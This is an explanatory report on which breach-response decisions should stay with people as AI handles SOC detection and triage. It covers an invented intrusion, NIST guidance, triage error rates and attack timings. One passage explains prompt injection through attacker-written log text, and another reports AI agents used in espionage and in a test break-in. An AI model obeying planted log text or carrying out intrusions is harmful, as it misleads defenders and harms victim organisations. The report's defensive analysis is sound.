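# Human judgement in breach response: which decisions should stay with people when AI tools handle detection and triage

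## How organisations detect and respond to a breach

Breach response begins at the first sign that someone has broken into an organisation's computer systems and ends when those systems run normally again and the organisation has told everyone it must tell. It usually starts in a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that watches for signs of attack. Software has long raised the alarms this team works from. It now also sorts and investigates them, and can sometimes act on them, so anyone who runs a SOC has to work out which decisions a person should still make and when waiting for that person makes the breach worse.

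An alert is an automated notice that some activity may be malicious, and most alerts are false. An incident is an event that people or software have judged to threaten an organisation's systems or data. A breach is an incident in which someone gains unauthorised access to systems or data, so a flood of junk traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but not a breach. The standard American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in April 2025 as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It also counts violations of an organisation's own security policy as incidents, and it leaves "data breach" undefined, so each organisation has to define the term to suit its own laws and circumstances.

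### An invented intrusion, from first alert to public notice

Suppose a freight company with 900 employees runs its own SOC on weekdays and pays an outside firm to watch its alerts at night. Such arrangements are common, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training company SANS. One Thursday evening, an intruder logs in to the company's remote-access service with the password of an accounts clerk, who had typed it into a fake login page the week before.

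A record of the login goes to the company's SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from across the network and compares them with rules and with a baseline of normal activity. The login matches a rule that an engineer at the company wrote months ago to flag sign-ins from countries where an employee has never worked, so the SIEM raises an alert. A SIEM does not respond to the alert itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), joint guidance with American and other agencies, assigns automated response to a separate kind of product. A SIEM can also analyse only the logs it receives. If a company connects ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that check who may log in), the SIEM will miss activity recorded only on the other two.

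An analyst at the night-watch firm now triages the alert, which means deciding whether to close it as harmless, investigate it or leave it for later. The analyst gives it a low priority because employees do travel and there is no other sign of trouble.

Twenty minutes later the intruder opens a session on the clerk's office laptop and tries to install a remote-control program. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the company's laptops and servers, records what programs do there, and flags or blocks behaviour that looks malicious. Here it quarantines the program, with no person involved in the decision. The intruder then switches to a remote-administration tool that the IT department also uses. Blocking that tool automatically would lock out the company's own technicians, so the company has set its EDR software only to raise an alert. More SOCs respond to alerts of this kind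 than to any other trigger. Of those who answered Crowley's question, 86% named them, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. Detection therefore still depends partly on employees, such as one who phones the help desk about a strange window on her screen.

The laptop alert and the odd login together match a second SIEM rule, and that match starts a playbook in the company's SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. A playbook is a script of steps to take when a particular event occurs. Some steps are clerical, such as opening a ticket or looking up the address that the login came from. Others are forceful, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among them. A SOAR platform runs whatever its owners have scripted, so a bad script will cut off employees who are doing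 their jobs. The Centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. The freight company has scripted the clerical steps and left the forceful ones to people.

The playbook also starts an agent built on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The agent queries the logs, using each result to choose the next query rather than following a fixed script, until it can give a verdict with supporting evidence. With the right permissions it could also carry out the response, but here it reports that an intruder probably controls the clerk's account and recommends isolating the laptop. The night analyst agrees, isolates it and declares an incident. The outside firm's contract allows him to do this; Nelson and colleagues want such contracts to specify what a provider may decide on a customer's behalf. The declaration brings in an incident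 lead, who runs the response from then on.

By then the intruder has found an administrator's saved password on the laptop and used it to log in to the server that holds the customer files. Disabling the administrator account would shut the intruder out, but it would also stop the overnight jobs that set the lorries' routes, because they run under the same account. The incident lead does not want to make that decision alone and rings the security chief (in many companies the chief information security officer, or CISO), who rings the operations director, an executive. They take an hour to agree to disable the account and take the server offline, and meanwhile the intruder copies 40,000 customer records.

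From here on, most of the decisions have little to do with computers. A lawyer works out which notification laws apply. The data protection officer, a role European law requires in some organisations to oversee their use of personal data, advises on how much the copied records could harm the customers. On Monday the intruder emails a demand for money and threatens to publish the records. The chief executive has to decide whether to pay, with the lawyer's advice, and needs the board's approval for a sum this size. Someone in human resources asks whether the clerk sold her password. Administrators rebuild the server, and the security chief decides when it is clean enough to reconnect. Ten days after the first login, the chief executive approves a public notice.

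### What NIST's guidance leaves to people

Nelson and colleagues sort this work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation: setting policy, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. At the freight company, Detect runs from the login rule to the analyst's declaration, Respond includes isolating the laptop, disabling the account and sending the notices, and Recover is rebuilding the server. The previous edition, from 2012, treated response as a separate job for a separate team. That made sense when, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves people from across the organisation.

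NIST labels each piece of its advice as either a recommendation (something an organisation should do) or a consideration (something it should think about doing). It recommends using software to filter events down to what people can look at, and having detection tools automatically report the incidents they have confirmed. It also recommends letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand, but automatic containment, in which software alone stops an intruder's progress, is only a consideration. An organisation can therefore follow all of NIST's recommendations without automatic containment, but not if its staff can no longer contain an incident themselves. NIST's preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity does, however, list automated incident response among the ways AI can strengthen a defence, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework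 Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The guidance is firmer about authority. Leaders may hold the power to decide high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service, and a written policy should name the roles that can confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Notifying regulators or the police requires management approval. The freight company had no such policy, which is why its security chief spent an hour on the telephone. Those calls were escalation in the ordinary sense of passing an alert or a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. (NIST uses "escalation" for adding resources or time, and "elevation" for involving higher management.) NIST's list of example roles includes neither the board nor the data protection officer. In practice a board will rarely decide anything on the night itself. It gets involved later, when the sums are large or the company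 has to answer for what it did.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Vendors and practitioners use a few stock phrases to describe how people and software divide the work. With a "human in the loop", the software waits for a person's approval before it acts. The agent proposes isolating the clerk's laptop, which stays connected until the analyst approves. With a "human on the loop", the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The agent disconnects the laptop at once and messages the analyst, who can reconnect it if she finds that the alert was a false alarm because the clerk is on holiday in Portugal.

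Under full autonomy, the software acts without anyone watching at the time, though somebody may review the logs afterwards. Antivirus programs have quarantined known malicious files this way for many years, as the EDR software did with the intruder's first program, and hardly anyone would want an analyst to approve each quarantine. A single company can use all of these arrangements on the same night, so it is more useful to ask which actions run without approval than whether "the SOC" is autonomous.

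### How far AI tools act alone in late 2026

AI security products can now handle an alert from investigation to response, according to their makers. In August 2026 the security company SentinelOne announced that its Purple AI and related automation software investigate alerts, reach verdicts and carry out responses, with each customer deciding where the software must stop for a person's approval. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* gives the company's own figures of more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and nearly three times as many alerts investigated as analysts reach by hand. These figures measure the volume of work and do not include an error rate. They also cover only investigation, which had been running in customers' systems since June. SentinelOne expected the new workflow features, which use the verdicts to trigger automated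 action, to become generally available later in the quarter.

Customers have been slower to let AI act without approval. The security vendor Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 people for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Of these, 14% said that AI in their SOC could act independently, including taking some remedial actions. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Independent action was reported by 18% of CISOs but only 9% of threat analysts, who work more directly with the tools. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what they have deployed, which seems the more likely explanation.

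*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a lower figure. It found that 78% of practitioners used AI in their security strategy, and 7% of those users, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, called their deployment fully autonomous, meaning it ran with very little oversight. Yet 39% listed automated incident response among their uses of AI, so much of what people call automated response must still involve a person. When asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 37% chose incident response and only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. This is odd, because a sensible response depends on that confirmation.

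None of this evidence is fully independent. Darktrace sells AI security products, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. Crowley's survey comes closest, because SANS sells training, though sponsors help pay for its surveys. He found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. The rest of the users were mostly analysts using a tool on their own initiative, without agreed rules for checking its output. His figures measure use rather than autonomy, but an organisation that has not written AI into its procedures is unlikely to have deliberately given it the power to disable accounts.

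Estimates of AI agent use vary widely. In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said they already used agentic AI. Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, reports Gartner's estimate, from *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026), that AI SOC agents have reached between 1% and 5% of their market, where such agents are defined as stand-alone systems that work across a customer's tools. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap, and Darktrace warns that some respondents may be misidentifying the kinds of AI they own. Use is rising, however. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a SOC-CMM survey found the use of AI agents in SOCs grew by 118% in a year, but only about 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value. Overall, the evidence suggests that most SOCs now use AI, that somewhere between one in twenty and one in seven let it take some action alone, and that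 a person usually still approves its actions.

Whether that person should be there depends on the decision. A breach response can involve seven of them:

- close an alert: whether the activity is harmless and nobody needs to look further
- contain: whether to isolate a machine or disable an account, and which one
- shut down: whether to switch off a service that the business or its customers depend on
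- report: whether the law requires notice to regulators, customers or the public, and by when
- pay: whether to give an extortionist money
- accuse: whether to treat an employee as a suspect
- restore: whether the intruder is really gone and the systems are safe to reconnect

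## What AI triage decides and how often it is wrong

Closing an alert is the first of these decisions and by far the most frequent, because a SOC has to close every alert or pass it on. Triage software can flag harmless activity as malicious, which is a false positive. It can also fail to flag malicious activity, or close it as harmless, which is a false negative.

### From alert to verdict

The freight company's first alert was about a sign-in from a country where the accounts clerk had never worked. A triage tool receives such an alert as a short record of the rule that fired, the time, the account and the address the login came from, and then has to choose how to investigate it. *CORTEX* (2025), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, describes a system of the same name in which a language-model agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven procedures, which cover matters such as new accounts,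 odd logins and suspicious commands. One procedure would escalate the clerk's alert if her last two logins were more than 500 miles apart and the time between them was too short for the journey.

Next the tool gathers context, such as the clerk's job, her usual devices and her account's other activity that evening. Choosing the right context is much of the work. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests which information to look at for a given alert. With its help, 13 people with no SOC experience classified alerts 21% more accurately. The test was small and included no professional analysts, so it is weak evidence of how much a trained team would gain.

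The tool also compares the alert with past cases. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos uses for its customers. The system, a statistical classifier rather than a language model, relies mainly on this kind of comparison. For each new alert, it calculates what share of similar alerts Sophos's analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. It also checks how long ago the customer last had an alert of this kind. If analysts have dismissed the freight company's last fifty foreign logins, the fifty-first will probably get a low score.

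Triage produces a verdict with some measure of confidence. AACT shows analysts a score from 0 to 10 and the factors that contributed most to it, while CORTEX writes a report that cites its evidence. A fixed rule then turns the verdict into an action. AACT closes any alert that scores below a threshold, and CORTEX escalates an alert if any of its procedures supports escalation. AACT takes about three seconds per alert and CORTEX about two and a half minutes, while triage by Sophos's analysts mostly takes 1 to 16 minutes.

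### Nobody checks most closed alerts

When a tool escalates an alert, a person looks at it and finds out whether the tool was wrong. A wrongly closed alert may get no further review. People then discover the mistake only if the intruder sets off another alert, someone audits the closed ones, or the damage becomes obvious. It would make sense for a tool to investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it.

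In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,247 alerts to five widely used designs of language-model agent. The agents ran roughly as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. In four of the five designs, a smaller share of searches found anything before a closure than before an escalation.

A tool may also close an alert because there is too little evidence to classify it. CORTEX labels such alerts "undetermined" and counts them among those that need no action. Unless someone reads the undetermined alerts, the clerk's login is treated the same as one that the tool has shown to be harmless.

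### Why an accurate tool still raises mostly false alarms

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that a low error rate can still produce a great many errors. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real intrusions. Its triage tool escalates 98% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 2% of the harmless ones. Each day:

- real alerts escalated: 10 × 0.98 = 9.8
- harmless alerts escalated: 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200
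- real alerts closed: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

Analysts therefore receive about 210 escalations a day, and fewer than 5% of them are real. At 15 minutes each, they take about 52 analyst-hours, or full shifts for six to seven people, with nearly all that time spent on false alarms. The tool also closes a real alert every five days, which means 73 missed intrusions a year if each intrusion sets off a single alert. Many set off several, so the SOC will catch some of the 73 through a later alert, but the intruder will have had more time by then.

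The assumed rate of one real alert in a thousand may be too high. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, the same tool would still send analysts about 200 alerts a day, only one of them real.

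This also makes accuracy, the share of all alerts a tool gets right, nearly useless as a measure. A tool that closed every alert in the example would be 99.9% accurate. A buyer needs to know both the share of real threats the tool misses and the share of harmless alerts it escalates, because neither figure is very useful alone.

Reducing false positives helps analysts a great deal. If the tool wrongly escalated 0.2% of harmless alerts instead of 2%, the queue would fall from 210 to about 30, and a third of those would be real. But the easy way to reduce false positives is to close alerts more readily, which closes more real ones too. When Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on past alerts, they could remove 34% of the queue if they accepted wrongly closing 1.5% of the alerts that deserved investigation, and removing more of the queue would have meant wrongly closing more of those alerts.

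### What the tests found

There is little evidence from working SOCs. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only nine used real SOC data or a live deployment, and most of the rest used public test data. Some tests are also very small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a triage agent that got a perfect score on a test of six invented alerts.

AACT has the best record in live use. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts at Sophos and closed 61% of them. The company sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, and estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer a week. In all but two cases, AACT passed on other alerts from the same attack. But the alerts had already been filtered and deduplicated, and analysts chose to investigate about 13% of those in the study's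 dataset. Real cases were far more common there than in the example above, which made triage easier.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from production SOCs and report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools and 29.8% for a single agent without tools. They say they measured the share of real threats caught, but they do not report it separately. They also say they calculated the false-positive rate on alerts that the system judged to need no action, which is not how the term is normally used. Four of the seven authors work for the vendor Fluency Security.

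*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested the company's own investigation agent on 794 cases based on real incidents and replayed in controlled cloud accounts. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 2.9%, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the paper's figures for each type of attack imply a rejection rate nearer 69%. Attacks made up 60% of the cases, so the results don't show how much work false alarms would create in a SOC where almost every alert is harmless. But the harmless cases were designed to look suspicious, and an ordinary queue would contain many easier ones.

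The most useful newer test, by Tsegai and colleagues at two American universities and Google, replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a working SIEM. Each agent started with one alert and had to decide what to search for. The five standard designs all used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. The simplest design, which ran at most three searches and then answered, did best. Results got worse when agents searched for longer, took a majority vote over several attempts or reviewed their own answers.

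The same researchers then built AIDA, a more elaborate system. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict, a second challenges that verdict using only the evidence, and a third makes the final decision. The third agent can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, which shows that the earlier 40% miss rate was a fault of the design as much as of the model.

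These results do not show that AIDA would have caught the freight company's intruder. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of website scanning. The 433 alerts about successful mail logins were all harmless, so an agent that closed every one unread would have been right each time. An intruder with a stolen password produces the same kind of alert.

We can calculate both error rates from these two tests, and the table applies those rates to the invented SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because error rates measured on one set of alerts rarely carry over to another.

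| Tool | Real alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Real alerts missed in a year | Escalations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 2% | 73 | 210 |
| AWS agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 2.9% | 26.6% | 108 | 2,670 |
| Simplest GPT-4.1 agent (Tsegai and colleagues) | 40.4% | 0.1% | 1,480 | 16 |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 3.1% | 1.2% | 114 | 127 |

The simplest agent would look very good to a tired SOC team. It sends them 16 alerts a day, six of which are real, but it fails to pass on four other real alerts, and the team would have no way of knowing about them.

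### When the right answer is an analyst's opinion

Tests of AACT on past alerts compare its verdicts with analysts' decisions, which can be wrong. AACT learns to predict whether an analyst would investigate an alert, and Sophos labels an alert benign as soon as an analyst leaves it out of an investigation. If the analyst was mistaken, AACT learns the mistake, and the test counts the same mistake as correct. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge this. Customers usually report such errors, and Sophos corrects the labels before it next trains the model, but AACT's live scores depend on what analysts decided in the last few days. Both incidents that AACT missed altogether came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

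AACT's false-negative rate of 1.36% measures disagreement with the analysts who checked the sample. Experts also disagree with each other. In the AWS test, security engineers with three to eight years' experience labelled the cases, and they agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions before discussing the rest. If a tool is said to agree with analysts 98% of the time, that figure should be compared with how often the analysts agree with each other.

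Researchers can avoid this problem by staging the attacks themselves, since they then know which activity was malicious, but the resulting data is artificial. Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on alerts from the Austrian Institute of Technology's simulated networks, the same family of data that Tsegai and colleagues used, and it missed 9.03% of attack alerts. A crude rule based only on how often each type of alert had been malicious in the past missed 12.4%, which suggests that the simulated alerts were much less varied than those at Sophos. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that combines analysts' verdicts with business context, a record of how the analysts investigated and at least six months of alerts.

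Even when the correct answers are known, the method of counting can change the result. DeepCASE, an earlier triage system, does not score some alerts. On the simulated data, it caught 93% of attack alerts if the unscored ones are excluded and 67% if they count as misses. A SOC that sends every unscored alert to an analyst can rely on the 93% figure, but one that lets them expire should expect something closer to 67%.

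### The errors that matter most

Many alerts make sense only to someone who knows the business. A large file transfer at two in the morning may be theft, or it may be part of an announced move to a new server. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving triage agents access to account roles, approved maintenance and records of planned changes. That would settle many cases, but when nobody has recorded the answer, a person has to find out, for example by calling an employee to ask whether she is abroad. Human analysts at outside firms have the same difficulty because they often know little about how each customer works.

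Unfamiliar attacks are harder for any tool that relies on past cases. If a customer has never had a type of alert, AACT sets that customer's past investigation rate for it to zero, the same value as for a type that analysts always dismiss. Other measures, including how recently the alert type appeared, can offset this, and Turcotte and colleagues say a more principled method is possible. A SOC also cannot assume that a tool that works well elsewhere will work on its own network. Only one of the 87 studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey tested a system in more than one environment. AIDA did reasonably well when its makers tested it on a second simulated network with different attacks, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts.

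Missing logs are particularly dangerous because an empty search result can look like evidence that no attack occurred. One of the five standard designs closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five designs, about a third of the missed attacks followed investigations that had found no records. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched for the wrong thing, or that the relevant machine never sent its logs to the SIEM. If the freight company's intruder had used one of the two unconnected directory servers, every search for that activity would have come back empty. Gaps in the logs can also cause false alarms. The AWS agent correctly rejected only 48% of the false alarms about malicious files, and Begimher and colleagues attribute its weak results on such cases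 to limited records of activity inside a machine.

Confidence scores can also mislead. If scores are well calibrated, 99 out of 100 alerts closed with 99% confidence are harmless, but language models can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In one of AIDA's investigations, the first agent reported 95% confidence that seven quick logins to a mail account were an attack. The logins were harmless, and the second agent noted that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. In two designs where an agent checked its own work, the check added more errors than it fixed. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. AIDA's separate judging agent overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but all 31 were false alarms, so this check caught no missed attacks.

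Good calibration is not enough either when attacks are this rare. In the invented SOC, 99.9% of alerts are harmless. An alert that a well-calibrated tool calls harmless with 99% confidence is therefore ten times as likely to be a real attack as an average alert, and closing it would be a mistake. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally serious. It proposes calibrating the scores first and then setting thresholds by how serious each error is. According to Ndichu and colleagues, its evaluation used a public dataset rather than a working SOC.

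Language-model tools are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an intruder plants text that the model takes as an instruction. This is possible because logs record text that anyone using the system can choose, such as file names and messages. Wei and colleagues list prompt injection among CORTEX's possible weaknesses, and Ndichu and colleagues call protection against it an urgent priority, yet few triage studies test their systems against an attacker who adapts to them. Tsegai and colleagues tested on network activity from early 2022, before anyone had reason to write log entries for a language model to read, so their miss rates do not account for prompt injection. AACT does not follow written instructions. To fool it, an intruder would have to behave harmlessly for long enough that analysts began dismissing the alerts, which Turcotte and colleagues consider unlikely.

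### The alerts that nobody reads

Supporters of AI triage can accept all of this and still reply that the tool shouldn't be compared with analysts who read every alert carefully, because without it analysts would leave many alerts unread. Rapid7 (2025) cites a survey in which SOC teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignoring 67% of them. These are the teams' own estimates, quoted by a company that sells AI triage, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

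Without triage, reading 10,000 alerts a day at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 analysts. In the 52 hours a day that the example tool's escalations require, a team could read about 210 alerts. If it picked them at random, it would find one real alert every five days, compared with nearly ten a day among the tool's escalations.

SOCs sort their alert queues rather than picking at random, which helps, but perhaps not enough. *CT0* (2026) tested how many attacks would reach analysts who could review only a quarter of the alert groups in a large simulated dataset. Ranking the groups by the number of alerts in each brought 42.4% of the attack groups to the analysts, so more than half went unread. Ranking them with an AI model brought only 6.0%, well below what picking at random would achieve. The model had only the alert's signature and a rough count, but the result is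 still a good reason to compare any new tool with a simple sorting rule as well as with an unsorted queue.

Analysts also make mistakes on the alerts they do read. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. They cite SOC operational data but do not say which SOCs it covers or how the rates were measured. If the figures are right, a team that could read the whole queue in the example would still miss between 365 and 550 real alerts a year. At their respective error rates, AIDA would miss 114 and the simplest agent about 1,480.

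On this evidence, a good triage tool probably misses fewer attacks than an overloaded team, though a poor one misses more than a team that can keep up. A SOC with thousands of alerts a day cannot realistically leave all closures to people, but people can decide how many real alerts they are willing to miss. Ndichu and colleagues give a false-negative rate below 2% as the usual limit in production. Sophos's experts accepted AACT's 1.36%, partly because analysts with more alerts to get through are more likely to mislabel them. The SOC should choose this threshold itself rather than keep the vendor's default, because it determines what happens to far more alerts than any analyst will read.

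## How fast intruders move and how long approval takes

The best argument for taking people out of breach response is that they act too slowly. An intruder who has just broken in usually controls one machine or account, and cutting it off may be enough. Once the intruder reaches a second system, the defenders have to find everything the intruder has touched, and they may miss something. If the intruder gets there before a person can approve the cutoff, the approval comes too late. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated, by contrast, may lose an hour's work. Sean Malone, security chief at the vendor BeyondTrust, makes this case in SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*. When the fastest intruders are stealing data in about an hour, he says, "you don't have time for handoffs, ticket queues".

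### From first access to theft and ransomware

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, which it describes as a 65% increase in speed over 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. The announcement doesn't include a median or the number of intrusions. A few slow intruders can raise an average substantially, so more than half may well have moved in under 29 minutes. But the average leaves out intruders who never reached a second system.

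Theft usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft "in the fastest cases". The company's press release, reprinted as KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, in a set of more than 750 cases from October 2024 to September 2025.

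*Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026) gives a more typical figure. In the 661 cases it analyses, from November 2024 to October 2025, data theft came about 79 hours after the attack began, though Sophos doesn't say whether this is an average or a median. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to first try to get into Active Directory, the Microsoft software that controls who can log in to what on many company networks. An intruder who takes it over can control almost every account on the network. Of the organisations studied, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, so they resemble the freight company in size.

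The typical time to ransomware has to be inferred from dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before being detected. In cases handled by Sophos's incident-response teams, the median dwell time was five days overall and six days for cases without ransomware, so the median for ransomware cases can't be more than five days. Ransomware tends to be noticed because it makes files unreadable and the criminals want the victim to know whom to pay. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations by Google's incident-response business, the attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Dwell time is therefore a rough guide to when ransomware strikes, and it suggests days rather than minutes.

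| Time from first access to | Typical | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A second system | 29 minutes, average (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds, the record (CrowdStrike) |
| An attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours, median (Sophos) | no figure |
| Data theft | about 79 hours (Sophos) | 72 minutes, fastest quarter (KBI.Media); under 4 minutes, one case (CrowdStrike) |
| Ransomware | five days at most, inferred median (Sophos) | no figure |
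| Detection | 3 days, median (Sophos); 14 days, median (Mandiant) | no figure |

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The 22 seconds is not a breakout time, because the second group can use those tools whenever it likes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. In one of these, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand, which is enough time for a person to approve isolating a laptop. Security teams may not hurry, though, because the first infection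 looks minor, so Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wants them to give routine malware alerts high priority.

All four companies sell incident response or security software, and their headlines mostly use their fast figures. Their cases come from their own customers and from organisations that called for help, so they aren't a random sample of intrusions. Some of their slower figures weaken the argument for speed. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14, and it was 122 days for espionage. Even organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days. In the Sophos cases, data theft came 1.87 hours before detection, so quicker approval would not have saved that data.

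### Nights and weekends

Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks struck outside business hours, which it describes as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. Those hours make up only 50 of the 168 in a week, so 70% of attacks would fall outside them even if criminals chose their times at random. The share for data theft was 79%, which is not far above chance.

Of the 321 attacks from 2023 to 2025 whose start time Sophos could establish, 37% began between 11pm and 3am local time, more than twice the share an even spread would produce. Sophos thinks attackers want to stay out of sight, though some may be working office hours in another time zone. Ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the week, weekends included, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. A company that adds weekend cover but leaves weeknights empty would therefore have nobody on duty when many attacks begin.

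### Intrusions run by AI

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using its coding tool Claude Code for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. It also says that the AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

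Human hackers could not have kept up that pace. But a request rate doesn't measure breakout time, or how long the group took to get from a first login to the data. The attackers also kept a person involved in their most important decisions. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's view that a fully autonomous attack was still unlikely. That view now looks outdated, since by OpenAI's own account its agents probably broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

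Firms that investigate breaches saw little of this in 2025. Sophos's responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a deepfake video that the intended victim promptly reported. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both say AI has sped up attacks, but the figures they announced don't separate its effect from that of stolen passwords and better-organised criminals.

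Evidence from 2026 is thinner. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* covers the year to June and, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), is the first to count automated attacks as well as those carried out by hand. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in one campaign, criminals abusing a victim's access to AI models sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. In another case, a group that tricks employees over the telephone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Attacks on online services can be this quick because a single stolen login may open many services, so the intruder doesn't need to move from one computer to another. An approval process that involves waking someone up will not stop a theft that fast, whether or not AI is involved.

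### Where the time goes in an approval

An alert that needs approval waits in a queue until somebody notices and reads it. If that person can't authorize the action, they have to find someone who can, and then somebody has to carry it out. Security companies publish much more about how fast intruders move than about how long these steps take, so the evidence on these delays is patchy.

Queueing depends mainly on how busy the analysts are. Suppose one analyst is on duty, alerts arrive at random, and each takes 15 minutes on average, with wide variation. If the analyst takes them in order, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

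wait = 15 minutes × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

When an analyst is busy half the time, an alert waits 15 minutes on average. At 75% busy the average wait is 45 minutes, and at 90% it is two and a quarter hours. Better triage greatly shortens the wait. The invented SOC's improved tool passed on about 30 alerts a day, which would keep one analyst on duty around the clock busy 31% of the time, and the average wait would be seven minutes. The SOC could shorten the wait further by putting the most serious alerts first.

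Someone watching the screen can notice an alert in seconds, but an alert that arrives at midnight in an empty office may go unseen until morning. Overloaded teams never read some alerts at all.

Reading is the only step that has been measured directly. Turcotte and colleagues report that most triage by Sophos's analysts takes 1 to 16 minutes. A complicated intrusion takes longer. Palo Alto Networks says that in many of its cases the evidence was already in the logs, but the victims' teams had to piece it together from disconnected sources while the attack went on. Many of these organisations run 50 or more security products. An AI agent that gathers the evidence beforehand can shorten the reading step without making the decision.

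The freight company in the invented example took an hour to find someone with authority. Real delays probably vary widely with the time of night and the person's seniority. An organisation can measure its own delay by ringing its approvers at 2am and timing how long they take to answer.

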